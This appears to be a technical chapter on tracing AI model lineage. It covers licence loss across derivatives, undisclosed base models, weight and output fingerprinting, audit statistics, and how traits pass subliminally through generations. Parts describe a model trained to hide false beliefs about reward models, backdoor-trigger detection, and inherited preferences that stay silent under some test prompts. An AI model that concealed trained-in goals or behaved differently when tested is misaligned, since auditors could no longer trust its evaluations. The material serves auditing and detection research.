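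| State | Meaning | How the 4-bit file could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | The public evidence settles which terms apply | The start-up and the hobbyist both repeat the OpenRAIL licence |
| Inconsistent | A permissive licence contradicts upstream terms that derivatives must keep | The start-up repeats the licence, but the hobbyist replaces it with a permissive one |
| Undecidable–missing | The model has no licence that the method can classify | The hobbyist gives no licence |
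| Undecidable–ambiguous | The model has a licence, but upstream evidence is missing or a merge leaves an unresolved conflict | The hobbyist gives a licence, but the start-up gave none |

The first two states count as auditable because a contradiction is itself an audit finding. The last state shows how one careless developer affects everyone downstream. If the start-up leaves out its licence, a conscientious hobbyist can't fully repair the record by filling in another field.

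One hop from the restricted source, 38% of models were auditable. The share rose above half at some depths between two and four hops, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The share can rise with depth because each depth contains a different set of models. Missing licences were the main reason models could not be audited, but ambiguity also became more common with depth among models that stated a licence.

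This measure differs from the half-life because a developer who openly adopts a different licence may leave a model fully auditable even though the restriction is no longer visible.

Xu and colleagues put the "governance horizon", the first depth at which no more than 20% of models are auditable, at seven hops. The result depends on the cut-off. It is still seven hops at 10%, but drops to six at 30% and one at 40%. For most builders, the 38% auditable at one hop matters more than the horizon, because few products have seven generations of models behind them, but anyone who downloads a fine-tune is one hop from its base.

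### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, to find out whether all open software loses information this way. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for GPL-like, and averaged the scores of packages that depended on the GPL ones, directly or through other packages.

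The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one hop and 0.42 after two, then levelled off at about 0.3 to 0.4 for three hops. It rose at six hops, but that figure is based on only 80 packages. Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face comes from how people derive models and is not an inevitable result of openness.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The PyPI score measures how strict a licence is, while the audit states measure whether anyone can tell which terms apply. The researchers also excluded packages with no identifiable licence. They say such packages are rare, but missing licences were the biggest problem on Hugging Face, and the PyPI measure could not have detected them. PyPI is also no better at the first step, where its average score fell by nearly half, and the clearest difference appears only at later steps.

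Package records last longer because installers use them. An installer reads a Python package's list of dependencies to decide what to download, so leaving one out can stop the program from working, and somebody will complain. But a fine-tuned model runs just as well if its developer leaves `base_model` blank.

### Simulated remedies

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that a platform such as Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licences. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest licence among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if its ancestors' licences match. The third makes a declaration mandatory, so a model inherits a licence where it can and otherwise receives a default restriction. The researchers varied the share of incomplete records that the platform fixed and measured how far the horizon moved from the seven hops seen without any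 intervention.

| Share of gaps targeted | Strictest ancestor | Agreeing ancestors | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 hops | 7.0 hops | 7.3 hops |
| 50% | 7.0 hops | 7.0 hops | 8.5 hops |
| 75% | 8.5 hops | 8.4 hops | 19.8 hops |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 | More than 30 |

The figures are averages over 500 simulated runs. The average of 19.8 hops should be read cautiously, because individual runs ranged from 8 hops to more than 30 and the paper's single best estimate is only 9. The improvement at 50% is also modest.

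Mandatory declaration did better than an inheritance rule because it fills the gaps in the many incomplete records that have nothing to inherit. If no ancestor stated a licence, an inheritance rule leaves the licence missing, however strictly the platform enforces it, and the licences of later models become ambiguous too.

Part of this success comes from how the simulation defines a filled gap. A model with no known ancestor terms receives a restrictive licence by default, and the audit then treats it as settled. That is reasonable for permissions, since a platform can decide to treat missing terms as restrictive, but it would not reveal what the original developer intended. The simulation also assumes that nobody enters false information. Real developers sometimes do, so a builder also needs ways to check a declared lineage against the models themselves.

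### From licences to dispositions

Xu and colleagues' half-life of 1.31 hops describes the loss of licence terms, and it does not show how quickly a model's political framing or attitude to harm fades. A licence term vanishes from a page when a developer fails to copy it, but a disposition can persist in the weights even if nobody mentions it. It can even return after quantisation, as in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776.

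The study gives a reason to expect that written records of dispositions would often be lost. A licence is one of the easiest things to pass on, because it usually has a standard name, Hugging Face has a field for it, and copying it takes one line. A finding about behaviour needs much more explanation and has no standard field. If developers often fail to copy a licence, they will probably fail to copy a page of test results, though nobody has measured this.

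The real loss may also be greater because Xu and colleagues could follow a restriction only where they could identify a model's parent. A fine-tune uploaded with no mention of its base is not among the 133,812 descendants. Teacher models are even harder to trace. The researchers had a category for distillation, which they class as rare, but they could record a teacher only if the student's page gave some sign of it. They also excluded datasets, so their map would miss a chatbot that influenced a model only through a published set of its answers.

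A warning can also be preserved without being copied onto every page. If a derivative's parent is correctly identified, readers can look up the parent's record, even when the derivative's own page is otherwise bare. Xu and colleagues recommend mechanisms based on this principle, including licence information embedded in the weights and registries in which the platform itself records each derivation. They describe such tools as still at an early stage.

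A pointer to the base model's original entry is more useful for some facts than for others. Fine-tuning does not change the base model's name, hash or licence, so the developer of a derivative can rely on the entry for those. A behavioural score may no longer hold after fine-tuning, so it is mainly useful for identifying which test to repeat.

A default entry for behaviour would be worse than a gap. A platform can safely assume that an unlabelled model is restricted, because at worst some people will be more careful than they need to be. It cannot make a similarly safe assumption about whether a model deletes files or repeats a government's position. A mandatory field for behaviour would have to allow "not tested" as an answer, which Xu and colleagues' simulation would have counted as another gap.

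## Checking where a model came from

Records of a model's lineage often disappear through carelessness, but a developer may also knowingly omit the base model. In 2026, outsiders traced several prominent releases to an upstream model, sometimes within hours, mostly through a name or label that somebody had forgotten to change. Without such a clue, an auditor has to compare the models themselves.

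### Releases that outsiders traced

Cursor makes a popular AI tool for programmers. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model it advertised as "frontier-level coding intelligence" without naming a base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn intercepted the tool's requests and read the model name in them, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The name pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning ("rl"). Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, and it soon blocked it for Composer 2.

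Cursor confirmed the base model within hours. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company continued pretraining it on data that was mostly code. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November Cursor had told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

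HUMAIN is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In early September 2026, Sultan Alfaifi described its new Arabic model, humain-m3, as "100%" Saudi in a social media post. Readers noticed that the model had 428 billion parameters and used 23 billion of them for each token, the same numbers as M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Alfaifi then acknowledged that humain-m3 was based on MiniMax M3.

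Chinese media disagree about whether Alfaifi's claim was official. 虎嗅网's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, attributes it to the company, while 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), on the news site Phoenix, attributes it to a Saudi internet user. Although the post was misleading, HUMAIN's launch announcement, carried by GDN Online, disclosed the model's origin. It describes humain-m3 as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" and says that it was further pretrained on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic material. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reported the connection on 4 September.

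The Japanese technology group Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, with support from a government programme, and presented it as the largest high-performance model in Japan. According to Huxiu, developers opened its configuration file within hours and found the model type listed as `deepseek_v3`. Rakuten had also replaced DeepSeek's licence file with a different licence of its own. DeepSeek's MIT licence allows almost any use but requires copies to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten later added a notice crediting DeepSeek. Huxiu's commentary quotes no explanation from the company.

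The `deepseek_v3` label was a strong clue, but it would not have proved where the model came from. Software uses the label to choose which architecture to load, and a company could train a model with DeepSeek's architecture from scratch. Rakuten's decision to add the notice is better evidence.

A dispute arose in South Korea over a national contest to develop a "sovereign" AI model. According to Huxiu's commentary, at least three of the five finalist teams used Chinese open models. The components that process images and sound in Naver's model resembled Qwen's. SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's, and Upstage's project still contained copyright notices from Z.ai, the developer of GLM. The commentary relies on foreign press reports and includes no reply from any of the three companies.

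The Korean examples involve different kinds of borrowing. Code for running a model contains no weights, so a team could copy it and still train its own model. An image component copied with its weights would be an upstream model, though it might do little to influence how the system answers written questions.

The same commentary treats a shared design as proof of shared weights in the case of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that said it had trained its model from scratch. The evidence is that Sarvam's model uses two techniques associated with DeepSeek. But the commentary also says Inkling took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3, and Inkling contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

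### What counts as descent

Disputes like these are hard to settle without an agreed definition. In 2026 the American networking and security company Cisco published one, which it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. It defines provenance as the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights. Two models are linked if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The developer started training one model from the other's weights.
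- One model is a student distilled from the other.
- One is a quantised, pruned, merged or reformatted version of the other.
- The two are identical, byte for byte.
- A chain of such steps connects them.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count, including a shared tokenizer, a shared training objective and similar architectures developed independently. Models of different sizes from the same family don't count either, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated under this definition. Sarvam's use of DeepSeek's techniques would not make its model a derivative.

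Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link between a model and its parent: official documentation in which the developer names the parent and the method, verification of the files (for example, by matching hashes or comparing layers), and outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Cursor's technical report clearly qualifies, but the intercepted model name would not have, because Cisco rejects names as evidence.

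Cisco treats models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because it reasons that a false match can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while later reviews may catch a missed match. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to accuse a company of copying. A builder deciding which upstream models to test for an unwanted tendency should accept weaker evidence of a relationship, since an unnecessary test takes little effort.

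*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the provenance company VAIL, explains that the definition counts formal distillation as provenance but currently excludes training on synthetic data alone. Cisco argues more generally that reviewers can apply a narrow definition consistently and that a broader one would create many false links. If any model-written text in the training data created a link, most recent models might count as related to every popular chatbot.

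Synthetic data blurs this distinction, however, because a student model that imitates a teacher's written answers is learning from synthetic data, whether or not its developer calls the process distillation. Cisco acknowledges the problem and expects to revise the definition. For now, the definition works better for licences than for behaviour. Tang and Yen's student models picked up attitudes to harm from correct science answers, even though they shared no weights with their teachers.

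Chang and colleagues do not ignore these other influences. They distinguish six categories of supply-chain information, and provenance in Cisco's sense is only one of them. Harvey's legal model Tenet shows how they differ:

| Category | What it covers | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released or distributed the model | Harvey |
| Model-weight provenance | The chain of trained weights | Kimi K3, adapted with a LoRA |
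| Data provenance | Where the training and test data came from | About 1,750 simulated legal assignments |
| Model-mediated training influence | Models that supplied data, labels, critiques or rewards | Kimi 2.6 as judge, plus an unnamed source of synthetic data |
| Operational control | Who hosts, updates or controls the running system | Harvey and any company that hosts the model for it |
| Behavioural characteristics | How the model is observed to behave | Results of tests on Tenet itself |

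### Hashes and signatures

Comparing hashes is the most reliable check, but it only shows whether two files are identical. It can detect a model that someone renamed and uploaded unchanged, but not one in which they altered even a single weight.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, runs a project called Model Signing that adapts digital signatures to AI models, which often consist of many large files. The software hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. A user can then check the whole model against one signature.

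Neither a hash nor a signature proves how a developer trained the model. If Rakuten had signed its first upload, the signature would have been valid even though DeepSeek's licence was missing. A company can also sign a statement about its model's lineage, but the signature shows only who made the statement. This is still useful because a company that signs a false statement can't easily deny having made it.

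### Comparing weights

When two files differ, an auditor can compare the weights they contain. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative remains recognisably close to its base. Two models trained from separate random starting points show almost no correlation between corresponding weights, even if their architectures are identical.

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares models using five measurements of their weights, known as weight fingerprints. The first two measure how a model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) relate to one another and how large they are. The third covers the normalisation layers, small components that rescale numbers inside the model and change little during fine-tuning. The fourth tracks how the magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last, and the fifth directly compares a sample of weights.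 The kit combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. In Cisco's tests, a threshold of 0.70 separated related models from unrelated ones.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit misclassified four of the 111. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantised copies, including models that another company had released under a new name. It also correctly separated Llama 2 from Open LLaMA, an independent reproduction with the same architecture. In all four errors, a developer had changed the model drastically, either by distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide or by completely rebuilding the vocabulary.

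These results are encouraging, but Cisco chose the test pairs for its own product. The kit's first stage can also classify two models as related because their specifications are identical, before it loads any weights. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's rule that a shared architecture is not evidence of descent, so an auditor should also check the weight score.

Other methods are designed to detect looser relationships. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure the overall size of each weight matrix W:

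t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the numbers in W)

Calculating t for every layer gives a curve from the model's first layer to its last. Chen and colleagues make one curve for each of seven types of matrix and measure how closely two models' curves rise and fall together. If one model has more layers than the other, they stretch the curves to the same length.

The study covers more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs with a shared base scored highest, followed by models of different sizes from the same series, and unrelated models scored lowest. Three earlier methods also identified shared bases but could not reliably distinguish same-series pairs from unrelated ones. One of them scored same-series pairs as low as unrelated pairs.

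Chen and colleagues treat that last result as a failure, but it is correct under Cisco's definition. Which method is better depends on the purpose. Models in a series usually share a training pipeline, so a political slant in one is a good reason to test the others. A shared pipeline is a much weaker reason to accuse someone of breaking a licence.

### Comparing outputs

Comparing two models' weights requires access to both sets. Outsiders had no access to Composer 2's weights, and HUMAIN initially offered humain-m3 only through its own platform and planned to release open weights later. Without the weights, an auditor has to rely on the model's outputs.

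VAIL makes behavioural fingerprints by giving every model the same input and recording the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. It uses these scores to estimate how the model's output responds to its input, and condenses the result into a list of numbers. Comparing two models' lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The method doesn't compare individual weights, but it needs the raw scores, which many commercial services do not reveal.

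A statistical provenance test can work with text alone. A test that Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025 gives two models the same prompts and measures whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models would. The comparison with unrelated models is needed because most models will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran this test on 160 derivatives from 16 families. They compared each derivative with its own base and with other bases, which gave 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones. The test found 146 of the true pairs and wrongly matched one false pair, giving a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%.

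The test is excellent for checking a specific suspicion but less reliable for a blind search. At the same rate of false alarms, comparing one model with all 3.3 million on Hugging Face would produce about 1,400 false matches, though this is a rough estimate because the rate rests on a single false alarm. An auditor therefore needs some other clue, such as Rakuten's configuration label, to narrow the search. A negative result also doesn't rule out that a model is a derivative, because the test missed 14 derivative pairs, about one in eleven.

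### Telling parent from child

Most of these tests give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't show which one is the parent. Release dates often settle the question, but a company may publish a model long after training it. Li and colleagues developed a method that infers the direction from the weights, using a third model from the same family as a "witness". For two models A and B and a witness W, it works as follows:

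1. Subtract A's weights from B's and from W's. This gives two directions of change, both starting at A.
2. Calculate the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is A's overlap.
3. Repeat the calculation starting from B.
4. Choose the model with the lower overlap as the parent.

As formulas, the two overlaps are:

overlap(A) = cos(B − A, W − A)

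overlap(B) = cos(A − B, W − B)

The method calculates these separately for many weight matrices and averages the results.

The method works because developers who fine-tune the same parent for different purposes usually change its weights in nearly unrelated directions. But from either child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. Suppose models have only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and the other child, the witness, at (0, 1). From the parent, the two children are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the first child, the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, so the overlap is about 0.71. The method chooses the model with the smaller overlap, which correctly identifies the one at (0, 0) as the parent.

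Li and colleagues tested 176 models: 16 bases and their 160 derivatives. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. It also found the original base in 15 of the 16 families, and a variant that uses only the main directions of change found all 16. It was less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face pages, so false declarations there would affect these figures.

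The mathematics also shows that the method gives the right answer only if ρ is less than λ/2, where ρ is the overlap measured from the true parent and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's change. If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, an overlap above 0.05 reverses the result. The method is therefore more likely to be wrong about lightly fine-tuned models.

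Choosing the wrong witness can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the base is at (0, 0), its fine-tune is at (1, 0), and the witness, a further fine-tune of that fine-tune, is at (1, 1). The overlap is 0.71 measured from the base and 0 measured from the first fine-tune, so the auditor would wrongly identify the first fine-tune as the parent. An auditor who doesn't already know how the models are related should try several witnesses and treat conflicting results as a warning.

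### The Nemotron and Qwen study

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are an unusually good test of whether fingerprints match documented lineage, because NVIDIA documents which ones it built on Alibaba's Qwen, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own weights. Chang and colleagues used this documentation to check Cisco's comparison of the models' weights and VAIL's comparison of their behavioural fingerprints. Both companies offer provenance tools, so they have an interest in showing that such tools work.

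For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. VAIL looked at the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159, and Cisco looked at the 15 most similar in a catalogue of 184. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 28.1% of the similar models VAIL found were Qwen models, 1.89 times their 14.9% share of the catalogue.

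| Original weights | Nemotron models, VAIL | Qwen neighbours, VAIL | Nemotron models, Cisco | Qwen neighbours, Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1% | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 10 | 20.4% | 9 | 11.9% |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9% | 6 | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | | 14.9% | | 12.0% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the results among the groups 100,000 times. An ordering at least as strong appeared once in VAIL's data and never in Cisco's. The result was also not just an effect of Qwen models being common. Qwen models made up exactly the same share of the neighbours of Google's models as of VAIL's catalogue, and a much smaller share of the neighbours of Meta's models.

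The study's method can distinguish groups of models by origin but would be a poor guide to where a single model came from. In VAIL's results, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 0% to 54% for Nemotron models built on Qwen, and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. A model with a 20% share could easily belong to either group. Several of the models also came from the same development series, so the study contains fewer independent cases than models.

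Chang and colleagues do not treat similarity as proof of descent. Two models may behave alike because their developers used the same data, teachers or tokenizer, or trained them to do well on the same benchmarks. Similar weights rule out some of these explanations, but statistical similarity alone still doesn't meet Cisco's standard of evidence. The researchers therefore took the lineage from NVIDIA's documentation and used the fingerprints only to check for consistency with it. In its summary of the study, Cisco recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate further.

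### Undeclared teachers and judges

The Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights show why teachers are hard to identify. VAIL compared behaviour and found unusually many Qwen models among these models' neighbours, but Cisco compared weights and did not. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic data, so Qwen may have been a teacher for these Nemotron models. Chang and colleagues consider this possible, but they can't rule out that the results differ because of chance or differences between the two catalogues or methods.

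If a model learned from an undeclared teacher, the two would be expected to behave similarly without having similar weights, but this pattern has other possible causes. For example, two companies might train their models on answers from the same commercial chatbot, and the models could then resemble each other even though neither had taught the other. An auditor would need to consider every plausible teacher, including private models that nobody outside the developer can test.

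A judge's influence is likely to be even harder to detect, because a judge contributes only scores. Kim and Choi could measure their judges' very small effects because they compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. An outside auditor has no such comparison, and the many other influences on a commercial model could easily hide such a small effect.

An auditor also cannot expect to identify a teacher or judge model from the kind of leftover evidence that revealed Composer 2's base model. A finished product still has to load its base model's architecture, and may send requests under the base model's name. It does not have to contact the teacher or judge after training, so the released files need not name either one.

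The best evidence is usually in the developer's own records, such as training settings, datasets and logs of requests to other models. Cisco suggests that buyers ask suppliers about distillation teachers and reward models before deploying a model. But even an honest supplier may not know if it bought a dataset from someone who did not record which model generated it.

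## Measuring what was inherited

A complete lineage shows which dispositions a model could have inherited. Later training or compression may have weakened a disposition or brought it back, so only tests of the finished model can show whether it has them. These tests do not show where the model's behaviour came from.

### An audit in steps

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example worries that its 4-bit model favours the company over its customers. It could run an audit in five steps:

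1. **List the upstream models.** These are the large company's base model, the start-up's fine-tune and the chatbot that wrote the 20,000 sample answers, plus any judge. The insurer notes which of them it can still run.
2. **State the dispositions to look for.** "Is the model fair?" is too vague to score. "When a customer asks about a rejected claim, does the draft leave out the right to appeal?" names a situation and a behaviour that two people could score the same way. Writing this down first stops the insurer from picking whichever result looks most interesting afterwards.
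3. **Run identical prompts on three models.** The insurer tests the parent, the derivative and an unrelated model with the same prompts and settings.
4. **Vary the conditions.** It repeats the test in each language its customers use, with and without the product's system prompt, and in different tasks, such as answering a question and drafting a letter.
5. **Report the differences with their uncertainty.**

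Here are some invented results for 430 different prompts:

| Model | Drafts that omit the right to appeal | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52 | 12.1% |
| Insurer's 4-bit file | 45 | 10.5% |
| Unrelated model | 9 | 2.1% |

The insurer's file omits the right to appeal 8.4 percentage points more often than the unrelated model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2 to 11.6 points. So the prompts alone don't explain the omissions. The file's rate is 1.6 points below the base model's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −5.9 to +2.6 points, so the insurer can't tell whether the later steps reduced omissions.

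An unrelated model can be hard to find because two model families may have learned from the same chatbot's outputs. Using two comparison models from different developers reduces this risk.

The fourth step can change the result completely, as when NVIDIA's Bolt answered questions about Taiwan differently in two Chinese scripts. It also multiplies the work, since three languages, three system prompts and two tasks make 18 conditions. Running 430 prompts in each condition on three models produces 23,220 answers. If the insurer runs 18 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if no real difference exists, so it should check any surprising result on new prompts.

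### How many prompts are enough

If a model shows a behaviour at a true rate p, the chance of seeing it zero times in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 300 trials, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%. A service that writes 10,000 letters a day could therefore pass such a test and still produce nearly 100 bad ones a day.

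The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. If a model omits the right to appeal once, it will probably do so again when it gets the same question. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly answers to the same prompt agree, from 0 (no more than answers to different prompts) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, 300 answers (15 to each of 20 prompts) provide only as much information as about 38 independent answers, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 8%. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually write more prompts instead of drawing more answers to each.

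Comparing two models takes more data than ruling out a common behaviour in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about this many prompts per model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | about 46 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
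| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The formula treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. Because the audit gives both models the same prompts, the insurer can compare the answers pair by pair, and it will need fewer prompts if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

### What attribution requires

The audit can't prove that the insurer's file inherited its omissions from the base model. The start-up's training might have removed them, and the chatbot's sample answers might have put them back. To establish the cause, someone has to change one upstream model and keep everything else the same.

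For a base model, that means applying the same post-training to different bases, as Christian and colleagues did with their Llama and Gemma reward models. For a teacher, it means training the same student on different teachers' answers to the same questions, as Tang and Yen did with attitudes to harm. The effect of choosing base A over base B is then:

effect = average rate over training runs from A − average rate over training runs from B

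Both averages need several training runs. Testing one trained model on thousands of prompts gives a precise figure for that model but doesn't show what a second run would produce. Dang and colleagues' deletion-prone agents, for example, differed widely from one run to the next.

Few builders can afford this at full scale. Some could use smaller models from the same families or a fraction of the data, but the results may not hold for the full-sized model.

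Testing the base model before training it takes much less work. If the tendency is already there and remains afterwards, the builder's own training didn't introduce it. The same check is less useful for a teacher, because the questions or the training method may also change the student during distillation, and the builder can't separate their effects from the teacher's without a second teacher for comparison.

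What a builder may reasonably claim depends on which tests it ran:

| Evidence | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Lineage only | The model could have inherited the disposition |
| Tests of the derivative | The model shows it at this rate under these conditions |
| Tests of the parent and derivative | The parent already had it, and the derivative still does |
| Tests of an unrelated model as well | The pattern is consistent with inheritance and isn't common to all models |
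| Repeated training with a different base or teacher | The choice of base or teacher changed the rate by this much in this set-up |

### A preference passed through ten generations

The most detailed study of inheritance over several hops shows how much the test conditions matter. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues passed a liking for owls down a chain of models that trained only on numbers.

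The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher, on 90 examples that named the owl. The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen, the student, on the continuations that passed a numbers-only filter. That student generated the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three such lineages.

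At each generation, the researchers asked the model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across the three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. In the tenth generation, the mentions came from six to nine of the 20 questions in each lineage, so a single odd prompt was not responsible.

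Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the models' activations. Their probe works in three steps:

d(r) = average over questions q of [h(teacher r, q) − h(base, q)]

v(r) = d(s) + d(t), rescaled to length 1

score(M, q) = v(r) · [h(M, q) − h(base, q)]

h is the list of activations in one layer of the model at the last token of the prompt. The first line measures how far the owl training moved teacher r from the original Qwen. The second combines the movements of the other two teachers, s and t, into one direction. The third measures how far model M, a student in lineage r, has moved along that direction. The direction leaves out the student's own teacher, so the score can't simply reflect that teacher's quirks.

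By the tenth generation, the score at layer 24 of 28 was still about 57.5% of the teachers' score. After the first generation, it fell more slowly than the rate of owl answers.

All the training used Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers changed the prompt for testing, the preference almost or entirely disappeared from the tenth generation's answers:

| System prompt | Answers that mention owls | Questions with a positive probe score |
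|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 of 180 | All 20 in each lineage |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | All 20 in each lineage |
| "You are ChatGPT, a helpful assistant made by OpenAI." | 3 of 180 | All 20 in each lineage |

With the empty prompt, the students' scores at layer 24 were still 26% to 29% of their teachers' scores. A control lineage whose first model had no preference for owls scored close to zero.

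A positive score could reflect some other change, so Vo and colleagues also tested whether the students' activations could produce the behaviour. They calculated the average difference between the activations of a tenth-generation student and those of the original Qwen, then added it to the original's activations as it wrote. With the empty prompt and the strongest reported setting, the original mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, compared with none when the same procedure was applied using the control lineage. The students had therefore kept something that could cause the preference, even with the empty prompt, where they never expressed it. A builder who tested one of these students without a system prompt would have recorded no owls, while customers using the default prompt would have seen them in about a fifth of comparable answers.

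The study covers only one small model, one harmless preference and low-rank training, and every student started from the same base as its teacher. The researchers also chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced many usable number sequences. Eight teachers trained the same way all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The preference disappeared in a lineage whose teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers. The 21.1% figure therefore describes only these three lineages.

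The zero under the empty prompt is also uncertain, because zero out of 20 in a lineage, counted by question, is compatible with a true rate of up to 16.1%. The probe requires the original teachers and knowledge of the trait, which an outside auditor would usually lack. Directions built without the teachers were poor substitutes. One made only from two sets of prompts about dolphins also gave the students positive scores.

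### Comparing a model with its parent

The audit can only find dispositions that someone thought to test for. Model diffing is a way to look for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as identifying differences between two models' features (activation patterns that correspond to concepts) or circuits (parts of a model that work together on a task).

A builder usually compares a derivative with its parent, which shows what changed during training. The comparison can expose a habit learned from a teacher or judge, but not a disposition that came with the parent's weights and survived unchanged, because both models have it. To find such a disposition, the builder has to compare the derivative with an unrelated model.

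One of the simplest methods needs only the models' raw scores for possible next tokens, known as logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each token v after each piece of text x:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. Researchers count how often each token is among the 100 whose scores increase the most. The first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts are enough.

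They tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it was inappropriate. The tokens that rose most included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another belief. The method found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Using Spanish or multilingual text also raised words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the choice of language affects the results here too.

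This method is useful as a first pass, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched words to it. A builder who saw only "chocolate" would know to investigate chocolate but not what was wrong. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

Success rates for different diffing methods are hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers score one leading method on whether it catches individual inputs that trigger a backdoor, and another on how well an AI agent describes the purpose of the fine-tuning. Most tests also use models with deliberately planted changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues tested their method on ten such models with at most 9 billion parameters, including cases of subliminal learning. The method did better than related ones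 but only matched those that use a different approach.

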